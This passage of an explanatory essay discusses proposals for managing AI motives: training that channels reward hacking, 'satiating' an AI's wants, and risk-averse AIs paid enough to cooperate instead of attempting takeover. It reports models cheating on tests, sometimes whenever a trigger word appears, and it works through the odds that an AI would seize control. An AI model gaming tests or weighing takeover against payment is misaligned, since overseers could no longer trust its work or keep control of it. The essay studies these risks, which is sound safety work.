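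| Spillway, with the 200 examples | about 10% |
| Spillway, without the examples | about 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | about 50% |
| Instruction describing this particular cheat | about 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway method an advantage, because the models with inoculation prompts had no preparatory training. The 200 examples also taught the same kind of cheating that the programming problems rewarded, but developers often won't know in advance how a model will cheat. The test used only ten problems.

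It is also doubtful that the model wanted what it was meant to want. When unsatiated, it cheated even on simple tasks with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. It may have just learned to cheat whenever its instructions included the word "unsatiated". Researchers could check by describing a new scoring rule without the words "satiated" or "unsatiated" and seeing whether the model follows it. They also haven't tested whether satiation makes a model less useful.

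A commenter on the satiation proposal suggested training an AI to want something unrelated to scores, such as a tungsten cube staying on an executive's desk. The AI would value each year of the cube staying there about 21 per cent less than the year before, so half the total value would come from the first three years. Developers could satisfy this want without affecting training. The commenter still thought a want for reward was probably better, because AIs are likely to want reward anyway and that want is easier to train in.

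As with the AI that guarded its red car, the discount would discourage a risky attempt to seize control as long as the cube was fairly safe. But wanting a cube wouldn't give the AI a harmless reason to cheat on a faulty test, so training that rewarded cheating could still strengthen a more dangerous motive.

### Making expensive wants cheaper

Satiation works only if the AI's wants are already cheap to satisfy. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal for risk-averse AIs, published by Forethought, could make even a want for unlimited resources cheap enough to manage. Their example AI values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). It always prefers more money, but $500 gives it more than 99 per cent of the value it could get from any amount.

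Suppose this AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 51 per cent chance of getting the payment it has been promised if it cooperates. A payment of x dollars is enough if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which means that x must be above 100 ln 51, or about $393. If the AI discounts later payments by 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than 98 per cent of the universe. If the risk-averse AI's trust fell to 50 per cent, though, no payment would be enough.

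Because extra money matters so little to such an AI, outsiders couldn't easily bribe it with larger sums. They would have to be more believable than its developers, and if they were, they could win it over for just as little money.

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, so its caution would have to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes choices and tested it on ones with astronomical stakes. Before training, it chose the cautious option, which stands for cooperating with people, 2 per cent of the time. The best training methods raised this to about 70 per cent, which the researchers don't consider reliable enough for a failsafe.

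*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) instead trained four models to behave as if their instructions included a written description of a risk-averse character. The training left out questions in the format of the main test. When the researchers varied that format, their best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90 and 95 per cent of cases on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the usual format. For the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted.

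All four models also became more likely to express a preference for immediate rewards. That might make a slow takeover less attractive, but it shows that the training changed more than their attitude to risk.

Without special training, many newer models seem less cautious than older ones. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 at about 9.3, while GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral on their measure. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other recent models, so the trend isn't inevitable.

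Newer models may recognise a lottery question as a calculation and work out the average payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. A model could choose $40 over a 50% chance of $100 and still cheat when it thinks it can pass a test that way.
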